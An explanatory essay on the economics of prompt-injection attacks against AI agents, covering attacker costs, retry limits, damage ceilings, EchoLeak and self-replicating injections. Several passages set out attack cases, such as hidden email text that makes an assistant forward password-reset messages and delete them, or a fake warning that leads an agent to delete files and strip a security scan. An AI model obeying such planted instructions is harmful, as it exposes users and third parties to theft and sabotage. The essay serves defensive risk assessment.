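Replacing Meta-SecAlign with SecPO raised the mean cost of a successful search from $5.92 to $34.90, a factor of about six. If failed searches are included, the cost per success rose by a factor of about 75, because the attacker also spends money on the many tasks it can't break. But a sensible attacker would give up before 800 attempts. Half of the successful searches against SecPO took no more than 96 attempts, so stopping there would lower the cost per success to roughly $300.

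An attack that costs $300 isn't worth making for a $60 refund, although one that costs $34.90 might have seemed to be. A $5,000 supplier payment is still worth attacking at $300 if the criminal can keep most of it, but not if reversed transfers and money mules leave them with $50. A cost of $300 or $1,300 wouldn't deter someone who could sell a payroll file for $200,000. SecPO's improvement therefore deters attacks on many small prizes but hardly any large ones.

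Even these figures may be too high. The $34.90 is an average over just seven successful attacks, and the attacker used an expensive model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also released a version that uses cheaper models and can make all 800 attempts on all 80 tasks for less than $200. If it broke the same seven tasks, each success would cost less than $29, but the results for Argon suggest a weaker attacker might break fewer.

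Criminals may also have trouble getting help from the strongest models. Chen, Peng and colleagues observed that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models refused to help build such attacks, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still agreed to. DeepMind's researchers could use Argon as an attacker partly because they ran it without safety classifiers. Defenders will keep this advantage only as long as the models that agree to help are weaker than the ones that refuse.

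A larger prize also justifies more attempts. Suppose an attacker faces GPT-5.6 Sol, believes the SABER estimates above, and pays 15 cents per attempt, about what each attempt against the SecPO model cost. The attacker should stop when the next attempt's chance of success, multiplied by the prize, falls below 15 cents. For a $50 prize, that happens after about 44 attempts, which give a 30% chance of at least one success. For a $5,000 prize, it happens after nearly 4,900 attempts, which give a 64% chance. The model is therefore about twice as likely to fail with the larger prize, only because the attacker has reason to keep trying.

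### What makes another attempt expensive

For many attacks, paying for computing is the smallest burden of retrying. The attacker also has to avoid detection, may need new accounts, and has to find out why the last attempt failed.

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, argue that every additional query gives the defender another chance to notice the attack and step in. They propose a score that discounts successful attacks that needed many queries. One jailbreak method succeeded against the model Vicuna 54% of the time but scored 45% after the discount. However, they chose the size of the discount themselves and didn't measure how often extra queries lead to detection.

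The effect is easy to calculate if the detection rate is known. Let *d* be the chance that monitoring catches a failed attempt, and assume that being caught ends the attack. An attacker who would otherwise keep trying forever then succeeds with chance:

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*]

If *p* is 0.2%, catching 1% of failed attempts leaves the attacker with a 17% chance of eventually succeeding, and catching 10% leaves a 2% chance. So catching 10% of failed attempts protects about as well as limiting the attacker to ten attempts, provided that somebody acts on the alert.

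An agent that ignores an injection without reporting it protects the user this time but lets the attacker try again without added risk. Reporting the injection makes the next attempt riskier. Successful attacks are harder to catch when the agent's final answer hides them, and Gray Swan argues that users can't protect themselves from an attack they can't see. An operator may therefore have to rely on reports of failed attempts for warning.

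Account bans work best against attackers who type into the chat. If a retailer closes an account after 20 suspicious messages, and a new account costs a fraudster $10 in phone numbers, cards and time, bans add 50 cents to the cost of each attempt. With *p* at 0.2%, each success costs an extra $250, which is far more than most refunds. Bans do little against someone who sends emails or edits a web page, because that person doesn't need an account with the operator.

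Attackers use feedback to decide what to change. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes attackers arriving at a successful indirect injection by repeatedly refining it based on the responses they observe. Kurakin and colleagues measured the value of one kind of feedback by letting a Gemini 3.8 Flash attacker read the target's written reasoning. At 150 queries, this access reduced Argon's resistance from 100% to 92% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 73% to 61%. An operator can remove this advantage by hiding the model's reasoning from users. It can also keep refusals vague, although this may annoy honest customers.

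Someone who emails fake invoices to a company's private agent gets very little feedback. They may learn only whether the money arrives, so their tenth attempt may be no better than their first.

Automation makes retries easier by replacing the attacker's time with computing. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red, its automated attacker, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in an indirect-injection test, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. A program can also keep attacking a difficult target for hours after a person might give up. Criminals can't get GPT-Red from OpenAI, but they can build weaker versions from open-weight models.

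### One text sent to many victims

An attacker can also make many attempts at once by sending the same text to many people. If 100,000 AI assistants read an email with a hidden instruction and 0.2% of them obey it, the attack succeeds 200 times. Each inbox receives only one attempt, so a limit on attempts per inbox would never apply.

For this kind of attack, *c*/*p* is accurate even when some targets are weaker than others, because the attacker tries each one only once and doesn't keep retrying the strong ones. The average failure rate on single attempts is therefore the right measure, as it was for the headphone seller. But the average doesn't show how clustered the failures will be. If all 100,000 people use the same assistant with similar settings, one text may work on nearly all of them and another on almost none.

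Mass sending also spreads the cost of searching for an attack. Finding one that beats the SecPO model costs $1,300, which isn't worthwhile for a single $50 prize. But if the attacker sends the finished text to 10,000 people and it works on 1% of them, the 100 prizes total $5,000, and the search costs 13 cents per recipient. The same search cost may therefore deter attacks on a custom agent at one company but not on a popular product whose users each have just as little to steal.

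The operator of a single agent sees only one strange email, which doesn't look like part of a campaign. An email provider, or the company that runs the model for thousands of customers, could notice the same text reaching many agents and block it. Either would have to act quickly, because most of the agents may read the email within the first few hours.

### Why a PIN can be good enough

People already trust security checks that sometimes fail at random. A stranger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN in one try, the same rate at which GPT-6 Astra failed on direct attacks in OpenAI's tests. Banks accept those odds because the card stops working after a few wrong guesses. A thief with three guesses gets in 0.03% of the time, but one with 10,000 guesses could try every PIN and would always get in.

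Fingerprint readers are also statistical. They compare two imperfect scans and accept a close enough match, so they occasionally accept the wrong person. If that happens once in 10,000 tries and a phone requires a passcode after five failures, a stranger has a 0.05% chance of unlocking it with a fingerprint. SP 800-63B, a digital identity guideline from the US standards agency NIST, applies the same principle by requiring limits on failed attempts.

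A model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is less safe than a bank card with a four-digit PIN, because a cash machine can detect every wrong PIN and lock the card after a few. An assistant often can't detect that an email was an attack, so it can't reliably count failed attempts. If it could recognize every failed attack, it could probably block most of the successful ones as well. Locking also works poorly when the attacker isn't the account holder, because anyone could disable an assistant that stopped reading email after three suspicious messages.

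An attacker who practises on their own copy of an assistant may need only one attempt on the victim's. A card thief can't prepare this way, because knowing their own PIN doesn't help them guess anyone else's. The odds of success also depend on the attacker, whereas every thief has the same odds of guessing a random PIN. Three attackers failed against Argon in every scenario, while a fourth succeeded in 13.

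PINs have some of the same problems in practice. Many people choose 1234 or a birthday, so a thief who tries common PINs has a better than 1 in 10,000 chance per guess. A gang with a thousand stolen cards can try 1234 once on each without locking any of them, just as a mass mailer can try one text on many inboxes.

An operator can still get some of the benefit of a limit on PIN attempts by counting something easier to recognize than attacks. For example, a shop's ordinary software could allow each logged-in customer two refund requests per order, however they word them. If the bot wrongly grants 1% of fraudulent requests, a fraudster has about a 2% chance of getting a refund on each order, and after two requests would have to buy something else to try again.

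## How much damage a single failure can do

Limiting an attacker's attempts makes a successful attack less likely but doesn't reduce the harm it does to the victim. That harm depends on the damage ceiling, the largest loss one hierarchy failure can cause given what the model can read and do. To estimate it, an operator can ask what the model can read, what it can change, whom it can contact, and whether anyone could undo what it did.

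Whether a loss is reversible can matter more than its size. A shop can restore a deleted product page from a backup, and a bank can often recall a transfer, but a company can't undo the leak of a price list to a competitor. In *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI points out that reading sensitive data may change nothing in a system, yet disclosing that data may be impossible to undo.

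OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. The term means nearly the same as "damage ceiling". If an agent prepares supplier payments and an accountant approves each one, the most the agent can do with the bank account on its own is draft a payment. But the approval covers only payments, so an agent that also reads supplier contracts might leak them through a channel that needs no approval.

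### How each permission raises the ceiling

Suppose the owner of a small furniture shop has an assistant and gives it more permissions over time.

| New permission | Worst result of one failure | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions from public web pages | Someone relies on a false statement about a price or delivery | Usually, for a few hundred dollars |
| Read the owner's mailbox | The assistant hides an urgent email or passes on a false bank account number | Often, if the owner notices in time |
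| Send and delete mail | A stranger gets the contents of the mailbox and the means to take over other accounts | No |
| Pay suppliers | A thief receives as much as the bank will transfer | Sometimes, if the bank acts quickly |

Before an assistant has access to its owner's mailbox, the worst case is a wrong answer, like the one that cost Air Canada C$812. With access, it can see private data, and anyone who knows the owner's address can send it text. The data can leak even if the assistant can reply only to the owner. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that there are almost limitless ways for data to get out. For example, a web address can contain stolen text, which reaches the attacker when the chat window loads an image from their server or the owner clicks a link to it. Even an assistant with read-only access can therefore leak mail if the chat window loads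 images from any server.

Permission to send mail probably increases the maximum damage the most. In Willison's example, an attacker emails the assistant and asks it to forward the owner's password-reset messages and then delete them from the inbox. The attacker could use those messages to take over any account that resets its password through that address, including the shop's website, so the potential loss is much larger than the contents of the mailbox. Deleting the messages also makes the attack harder for the owner to notice. Permission to make payments may add less than expected, because banks limit transfers and can reverse some of them.

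An agent that works in the user's own browser may get all these permissions at once. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that clicks and types in the browser just as the user would. ITPro reported that OpenAI told customers the impact of a successful attack could be "just as broad", since the agent can do much of what the user can. The most damage an attack can do then depends on which sites the user has logged in to, which the operator may not know.

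### Why a cap can matter more than a better model

Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a year on a shop's support bot that can issue refunds of up to $5,000, and 1% succeed. If every success takes the full amount, the shop loses $50,000 a year. A model that fails one-tenth as often would reduce the loss to $5,000. Keeping the old model and capping refunds at $50 would reduce the loss to $500, and probably less, because fewer fraudsters would bother trying for $50.

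The cap is also more dependable. A failure rate can rise when someone builds a better attacker, as Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini 4 Argon showed, but ordinary code can reject a $51 refund no matter who asks or how they word the request. That code has to be outside the model, because attacks are designed to override system prompt instructions such as "never refund more than $50." OpenAI recommends putting controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, so the payment system should enforce the cap.

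If an attacker can repeat the trick, the shop needs a daily limit on total refunds as well as a cap on each one. A thousand wrongful refunds of $50 in one night would cost it $50,000.

Setting the cap at the right level can be hard. OpenAI tested its automated attacker, GPT-Red, on a real vending machine in its office, run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. The machine had a minimum price of $0.50, so the agent couldn't give anything away. After practising on a simulated copy, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, and to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price. The minimum held, but it was far too low to protect expensive stock. GPT-Red also got the agent to cancel another customer's order, which no price limit could have prevented.

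An agent needs limits on the actions it can take as well as the money it can spend. OpenAI's enterprise guide gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may be within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody authorized the agent to do.

Read-only access prevents any loss that depends on the agent changing something. Even the most robust agent in the BrowseSafe++ tests gave in to some of the attacks that aimed to change an application's state, and those attacks would have failed against an agent that couldn't change it. But an employee then has to make every change. That may defeat the purpose of having an agent at a helpdesk that closes thousands of tickets a day, though it makes almost no difference for a tool that summarizes reports.

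### Two quick tests for a high ceiling

One test is whether a deployment has Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way of sending data out. A user can accidentally create this combination by connecting several harmless-looking tools, and sometimes one tool is enough. Willison describes a GitHub connector that could read both private code and public bug reports, which anyone can write, and could propose public changes that contained the private code.

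The trifecta is a test for data theft, so it misses damage that doesn't require sending anything out. An agent that deletes a customer database can ruin a company even if it can't contact anyone outside. An attack also doesn't have to move any data to turn off two-factor authentication, the extra login check that protects an account when someone steals its password. The Hacker News (2026) lists this among sample attacks on OpenAI's models.

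Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of these cases. The rule allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something, such as a file, an order or an account balance, so the rule would flag an agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete the customer database. An agent that needs all three properties should run only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

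Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. The assistant could be limited to reading mail from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work in a test environment with no real data, which removes B. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which limits C. Meta's travel assistant, which can search the web and see a user's private details, may open web addresses from trusted sources but not addresses it has built itself, so it can't hide the user's details in an address.

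An agent with only two of these properties can still cause harm. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram that labels any two of them "Safe". But an agent with no private data that reads the open web and fills in forms has only A and C, and a planted instruction could get it to make 300 fake bookings at a restaurant. Meta's text is more careful than the diagram. It presents the rule as a way to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that reads only trusted material but can change live systems. It has only B and C, but could still take down a company's website with no attacker involved.

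Neither test measures how much an agent could lose. An agent with a $20 gift card and one with access to a company's payroll account can get the same result on both. The tests help operators find dangerous combinations quickly, but operators still have to estimate the loss.

### EchoLeak

The EchoLeak vulnerability (CVE-2025-32711) shows that a single failure in an ordinary office assistant can do serious damage. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their emails and documents. Copilot had all three parts of the trifecta. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe how an outsider with no account could steal data by sending one crafted email.

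The employee didn't have to click anything, because Copilot could retrieve the email as background for an answer and follow the instructions in it. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In that attack, the model puts private data into a web address that leads to the attacker's server. EchoLeak also had to get past several defences, including a classifier that looks for injections and a filter that removes links.

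Aim Labs researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. GCVE's public record (2025) lists its technical impact as "total" and known exploitation as "none".

There are no known losses from the flaw. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence of malicious use, and Microsoft said attackers had not accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Microsoft is in the best position to know, but it has a reason to reassure customers. The flaw remained open for about four months after it was reported to Microsoft, so the lack of losses may be due as much to who found it first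 as to any safeguard.

*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) mentions three similar flaws that have appeared since, all in Salesforce's Agentforce. An attacker could hijack agents by filling in a sales-enquiry form, and the agents could then leak customer records, again without a click. Salesforce had fixed all three flaws by the time the researchers published them in September 2026.

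### When the average loss misleads

Losses are heavy-tailed when a few very large ones make up most of the total. The table gives an invented example for an agent with wide permissions.

| Loss from one failure | Share of failures | Contribution to the average loss |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 90% | $90 |
| $10,000 | 9% | $900 |
| $1 million | 0.9% | $9,000 |
| $100 million | 0.1% | $100,000 |

The average loss per failure is about $110,000, and the rarest kind of failure accounts for $100,000 of it. The operator's own records usually won't show this, because at 20 failures a year the operator has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of going a year without a loss of $1 million or more.

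A model that failed one-tenth as often would reduce the expected yearly loss from $2.2 million to $220,000. If the operator instead kept the old model and limited each loss to $10,000, the expected yearly loss would be about $22,000. A typical failure would still cost $100, but the operator would no longer face the losses above $10,000 that make up most of the expected loss.

Even the correct average is a poor guide if a single loss can bankrupt the company. Suppose a company worth $5 million runs the agent and has 20 failures a year. It has an 18% chance of at least one $100 million loss within ten years, and that loss would bankrupt it before it could make the money back. With the better model and no limit on losses, the chance would be 2%. A company might reasonably reject that risk even if the agent is profitable on average.

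Real operators won't have a table like this one, because they can't estimate the frequency of an event that has never happened to them. But they can often estimate the maximum damage from a single failure by listing what the agent can access. If the list includes the only copy of the company's accounts, the operator knows that one failure could be ruinous, even if they don't know how likely it is.

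### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a setting "low-stakes" if no small number of decisions matters much. Only the system's average behaviour matters, measured over a period much longer than people need to collect new data and retrain it. People can therefore correct errors before they add up to lasting harm. In a high-stakes setting, a few bad decisions can do damage that later correction can't repair.

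He also gives a mathematical version. Let *ρ* be the most that any one decision can matter, *k* the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from an earlier one, and *T* the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a well-behaved system, within a constant multiple of:

*ρ* × *k* × √*T*

If *T* grows a hundredfold, this limit grows only tenfold, so the allowed shortfall per decision falls to a tenth. Over a long enough run, the errors become small relative to everything the system does. But the guarantee doesn't help if *ρ* is the value of the whole company, because the limit then allows a loss larger than the company could survive. Retraining provably achieves such a limit for certain simple kinds of learning problem, but Christiano offers only an informal argument for neural networks.

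He was trying to isolate one part of the alignment problem, but *ρ* × *k* is also useful to an operator because it is the most damage that can happen before anyone fixes the fault. Suppose a support bot issues 100 refunds a day of at most $50 each, and staff check the log once a week. Even if every refund were wrong, the shop would lose at most $35,000 before someone noticed. With daily checks, it would lose at most $5,000. Frequent checks don't help if the agent can email out the payroll file, because the first failure does all the damage.

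Even a low-stakes setting can be dangerous if nobody recognizes the errors. Christiano notes that a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of which people understand. On a smaller scale, an injection might make a purchasing agent favour a supplier that charges 2% too much. No single order would matter, and the company could switch suppliers at any time, but unless somebody checks prices, it might overpay for years because every order looks normal.

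### Harm that spreads from one agent to the next

A single failure can do even more damage if the hijacked agent can hijack others. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red had found "self-replicating" prompt injections, which make an agent copy the injection into its own output. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese report on the finding, describes the simplest case. A user asks an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant and arrange a session. Hidden text in the email instructs the agent to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message, supposedly so that a scheduling system can index it. The agent does both, so its reply contains the hidden text, and another agent that reads the reply could do the same.

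Other examples were more destructive. In one, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. In another, the attack made an agent remove a security scan from a software build script. An agent could do either of these things even if it had no way to contact outsiders.

These results show only one agent reproducing an injection. As Cross points out, OpenAI's published examples don't include a chain of agents, and the company saw no effects outside simulated tools. The email and file attacks worked on research models based on GPT-5.4-mini, which is much weaker than the best current models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *从沙箱逃逸到AI“蠕虫”，OpenAI上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (2026) that OpenAI said it published the finding because this type of attack was new, not because of a real incident.

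In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built a self-replicating prompt called Morris-II that could spread between AI applications, make them take malicious actions, and contaminate the stored documents they relied on. In July 2026, Willison (2026) described a similar attack in Microsoft Word, found by Håkon Måløy. Hidden instructions in a source document make Copilot alter the document a user is writing and copy the instructions into it. The new document can then infect others without the original.

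The spread of such an attack depends on how many other agents each hijacked agent reaches (*m*) and the chance that each of those agents obeys (*p*). If *m* × *p* is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last on average, and the attack dies out. If it is above 1, the attack can keep growing until no agents are left to infect.

Suppose each hijacked assistant sends the text to 50 others. GPT-6 Luna fails on 4.2% of indirect attacks, so each hijacked assistant would hijack an average of 2.1 more, and an attack that started with one assistant could hijack about 1,700 in the tenth round alone. GPT-6 Astra fails on 0.21%, so the average would be 0.105 and the attack would soon die out. A refund cap wouldn't affect the spread, but a limit on outgoing mail could also stop it. If each Luna assistant could write to only 20 others without approval, the average would fall to 0.84, and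 the attack would eventually die out.

The real outcome would be less predictable, because assistants that run on the same model tend to fail together. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, Miessler imagines attackers collecting addresses for months and waiting to strike until most people have an AI reading their email. Nothing like this has happened yet, but an insurer that covers thousands of companies with the same assistant couldn't count on their losses happening at different times.

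Spread also weakens some of the usual precautions. An email assistant that reads messages only from close friends satisfies Meta's rule, but a friend's hijacked assistant can send an injection from the friend's real address. An infection can also last a long time. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, distinguishes an injection that disappears when the session ends from one that the agent writes into its permanent memory and reads again in every later session. To remove the second kind, someone has to find and delete the memory entry and any copies in files that other agents use.

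### Losses that fall on other people

An agent's failure often harms someone other than the person who deployed it. In the vending machine test, a customer who had nothing to do with the attack lost an order. A hijacked email assistant could send phishing messages to its user's friends or leak emails from people who never agreed to let an AI read them.

Courts can make the deployer cover some of these losses, as the tribunal did when it made Air Canada pay Jake Moffatt. OpenAI's enterprise guide also holds the deploying person or organization responsible for the outcome. But a victim may never learn which company leaked their home address, and a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets.

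The company in the heavy-tailed example above is worth $5 million, so a $100 million loss costs its owners $5 million, and the other $95 million falls on customers, lenders and anyone else the company owes. The owners bear only about $15,000 of the average loss of about $110,000 per failure. If they consider only their own losses, they will accept an agent that fails far more often than customers would want, and will see little reason to pay for a limit on the largest losses. A damage ceiling therefore has to count the losses of everyone a failure affects, including people who never chose to use the agent.

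## Working out a tolerable failure rate

The number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage they can do combine into one formula:

expected yearly loss from attack = number of campaigns × success within the attempts allowed × damage

A campaign is one attacker's whole effort against one target, whether that takes one attempt or 200. The middle term is the chance that at least one attempt works. An operator who can't estimate the average damage can use the damage ceiling, which gives a cautious answer.

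An operator choosing a model usually needs to run the formula backwards, starting from a loss it can accept:

tolerable success rate per campaign = acceptable yearly loss ÷ (number of campaigns × damage)

If a single successful attack could bankrupt the operator, the success rate also has to stay below the yearly chance of bankruptcy that the owners will accept, divided by the number of attack campaigns per year. The tolerable rate is then the lower of the two limits.

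Laboratories often publish only attempt-level rates, so the operator can divide the tolerable campaign rate by the number of attempts to get a tolerable attempt-level rate. This approximation is safe because the chance that at least one of 200 attempts works can't exceed the sum of their individual chances. However, it assumes that the published rate also holds for the attacker's later, better attempts.

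Because the formula is a product, a tenfold change in any input changes the loss tenfold. But some inputs could realistically vary much more than others, and the operator controls only some of them. The four deployments below illustrate this with invented values.

### A retailer's persona bot

A retailer's bot has 1,000,000 chats a year, and 2% of them contain an accidental conflict. The bot gets 5% of those conflicts wrong, and each failure costs $2 in goodwill. Nobody is attacking, so the formula for accidental losses applies. The 20,000 conflicts lead to 1,000 failures and a loss of $2,000 a year.

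A model that failed on only 1% of conflicts would save the retailer $1,600, which might not cover the cost of testing it and switching over. Even a bot that failed on every conflict would cost the retailer only $40,000 a year. If the retailer can accept losing $10,000 a year, the tolerable failure rate is 25%, and the average model in McCauley and colleagues' tests would fall well below that.

The $2 cost per failure is the input to worry about. Suppose one failure in 1,000 costs $5,000, because the bot breaks a rule against quoting trade prices and a business customer holds the retailer to the quote. The average cost per failure rises to about $7, and that single failure costs more than the other 999 combined. The retailer would gain more by finding the few rules that are expensive to break and enforcing them with ordinary software than by lowering the overall failure rate.

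### A refund agent with a $50 cap

A shop's support agent can issue one refund of up to $50 per customer. Each year 200 customers try to cheat it. In the worst case, all 200 succeed and the shop loses $10,000 that year.

If the shop can accept that loss, the tolerable failure rate is 100% and it doesn't need to know how reliable the model is. A model that resisted nine in ten attempts to cheat would save the shop at most $9,000.

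If the cap were raised to $5,000, the same 200 people could take $1 million, and the tolerable rate would fall to 1%. The larger amount would probably also attract more people and make each of them more persistent, so even 1% would be too high.

With each refund capped at $50, the shop's loss depends on how many customers cheat, which is uncertain. If someone posts a working message on a forum and 5,000 customers copy it, the loss rises to $250,000. The shop can't control how many people read the forum, but its payment software can stop automatic refunds once they reach a monthly limit and send the rest to staff. Honest customers would then wait longer in a busy month, so the limit has to be well above what they normally claim.

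### An email assistant with 100,000 users

An attacker sends the same message to 100,000 users of an email assistant. The assistant obeys it in 0.2% of mailboxes, and each success costs the victim $5,000, so 200 victims lose a total of $1 million. If the operator can accept only $10,000 in losses a year, it can tolerate at most two victims, which is a failure rate of 0.002%.

The 0.2% figure is hypothetical, but it is close to the single-attempt rates that Anthropic reported for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark and that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra on indirect attacks. The target is a hundred times lower than either. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

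| Change | Expected yearly loss | Tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | 0.002% |
| Attackers send ten such texts a year | $10,000,000 | 0.0002% |
| The assistant obeys in only 0.02% of mailboxes | $100,000 | 0.002% |
| The email provider blocks the text after 10,000 deliveries | $100,000 | 0.02% |
| The assistant can't send anything out, so a success costs $50 | $10,000 | 0.2% |

Only the last change meets the budget, and it doesn't require a better model. A tenfold improvement in the model or a quick response from the email provider would each still leave the operator ten times over budget, but the two together would be enough.

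The failures could also be clustered. If one text in 500 works on every mailbox and the others work on none, the expected loss is still $1 million, but it comes from a 0.2% chance of losing $500 million. An operator that could easily absorb 200 thefts might not survive a loss that large.

### A coding agent with production credentials

A software company gives its coding agent credentials for the live systems its customers use. One capable attacker a year makes 200 attempts to hijack the agent, and a success would cost $20 million. If the company accepts an expected loss of $20,000 a year, the attacker's chance of succeeding within 200 attempts can be at most 0.1%. If the attempts are independent, each one can have at most about a 0.0005% chance of success, or one in 200,000.

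Anthropic's coding test also gave the attacker 200 attempts. With probes switched on, the attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 4 of 40 scenarios. That 10% success rate would mean an expected loss of $2 million a year, a hundred times the budget. Anthropic's test conditions favour the attacker, but even if they overstate the danger tenfold, the expected loss would still be ten times what the company can accept.

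Even if monitoring stopped the attacker after 20 attempts, the tolerable success rate per attempt would rise only to 0.005%, still 36 times lower than the 0.18% that Anthropic measured. The number of campaigns is mostly a guess. If there were one serious attacker every ten years, the tolerable success rate would be 1%.

The company has the most control over the $20 million worst-case loss. It could issue keys that expire within an hour and give access to only one service, and keep backups that the agent can't touch. If those steps reduced the worst loss to $200,000, the tolerable failure rate would be 10%, roughly what Opus 5 achieved with probes. Forty scenarios are too few to measure Opus 5's rate precisely, but they are enough to show that it is far above 0.1%.

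### How industrial safety sets a failure rate

Engineers do a similar calculation for emergency shutdown systems, crane load indicators and other safety equipment. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sets different failure rates for different levels of risk. A short guide from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) gives the example of a machine whose blade has to stop when a worker lifts the cover to clean it. If the mechanism fails, the worker could lose a hand or just get a bruise, and they may lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. The mechanism has to be more reliable when the possible injury is worse or the worker is exposed to the blade more often.

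The standard has four levels of reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs). The table shows the allowed chance of failure for a safety function that has to act no more than once a year.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that to find the right SIL, an engineer needs to know how often the danger arises and how often an accident would be tolerable. Suppose a reactor overheats once every two years, and its owners will accept an explosion once in 1,000 years. The shutdown system can then fail at most once in every 500 overheatings, or 0.2% of the time, which is SIL 2. This is the same division as before, with overheating in place of campaigns.

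On this scale, the coding agent's target of 0.1% is at the strict end of SIL 2, and the email assistant's 0.002% is in SIL 4. The 10% measured for Opus 5 with probes just misses SIL 1. The comparison is loose because the standard also requires engineers to design and check a system more rigorously at each higher level, and nobody designs a language model's behaviour in that way.

Under the standard, if one system performs several safety functions that aren't sufficiently independent, the whole system has to meet the requirements for the most demanding one. An assistant that answers questions about holiday leave and also deploys code uses the same model for both, so the company has to hold it to the reliability that deploying code requires. The IEC also prioritizes removing a hazard through design over adding a function to control it. For the email assistant, that would mean removing its ability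 to send data out.

### When the hazard adapts

Unlike overheating in a reactor, an attack happens when someone chooses to launch it. According to the 2004 guide, IEC 61508 leaves out precautions against unauthorized people who interfere with a safety system.

The 2010 edition goes slightly further. It requires engineers to consider malicious action when they list hazards, and recommends a security analysis if such action is reasonably foreseeable. But *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* concludes that this edition requires no specific step to improve cybersecurity. The draft third edition also sets no requirements for malicious action beyond the hazard analysis, and refers readers to separate security standards. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists that edition as expected in early 2027.

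*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* also shows how an intruder can invalidate the numbers. Engineers may have designed a reactor assuming that it overheats once a year. Someone who breaks into the controls could make it overheat every day, or block the temperature readings so that the shutdown system never acts. Even careful measurements of how often the equipment fails by itself would not predict either attack.

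Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, make a more general objection to essentially the formula used here, which multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and its consequences. They argue that the two probabilities depend on what the attacker knows, which the defender usually doesn't know.

One of their invented examples shows how past attacks can mislead a defender.

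| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A for both groups. A looks four times as dangerous in the totals only because the skilled attackers mostly chose it. A defender who sees only the totals will spend the budget on stopping A. If better defences against A push the skilled attackers towards B, they will succeed more often than before.

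An operator could misread its logs in the same way. If attacks typed into the chat almost never work but instructions hidden in documents sometimes do, the chat may be well defended, or it may have faced only casual attempts by bored customers.

Brown and Cox also describe a patient attacker, who attacks only when the chance of success is high enough. Someone can do this by practising on their own copy of a browser agent, so the attempt that reaches the victim may be far more likely to work than the attempts in the operator's tests.

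Some researchers would use the formula despite these problems. Brown and Cox were responding to a paper by Barry Ezell and others that called expected loss a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. In *Improving Homeland Security Decisions*, Ezell defends using probabilities to assess adaptive attackers, acknowledges the limits of this approach, and wants analysts to test other methods alongside it.

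The formula is good enough for an operator to decide the easy cases. The refund agent is acceptable whatever the failure rate, and the email assistant misses its target by a factor of 100, so a threefold error in the number of attackers changes neither conclusion. The formula is much less trustworthy in close cases, or when the operator must choose between defences that attackers will respond to differently.

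Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss across all plausible attackers. Suppose the software company doesn't know whether its yearly attacker has a 1% or a 30% chance of hijacking the coding agent. It can buy a model that cuts the weaker attacker's chance to 0.1% but leaves the stronger attacker's at 30%, or it can restrict the agent's credentials so that a successful hijacking costs $2 million instead of $20 million. Against the weaker attacker, both options leave an expected loss of $20,000. Against the stronger one, the better model leaves $6 million and the restricted credentials leave $600,000. The company should therefore restrict the credentials, even though it doesn't know which attacker it will face.

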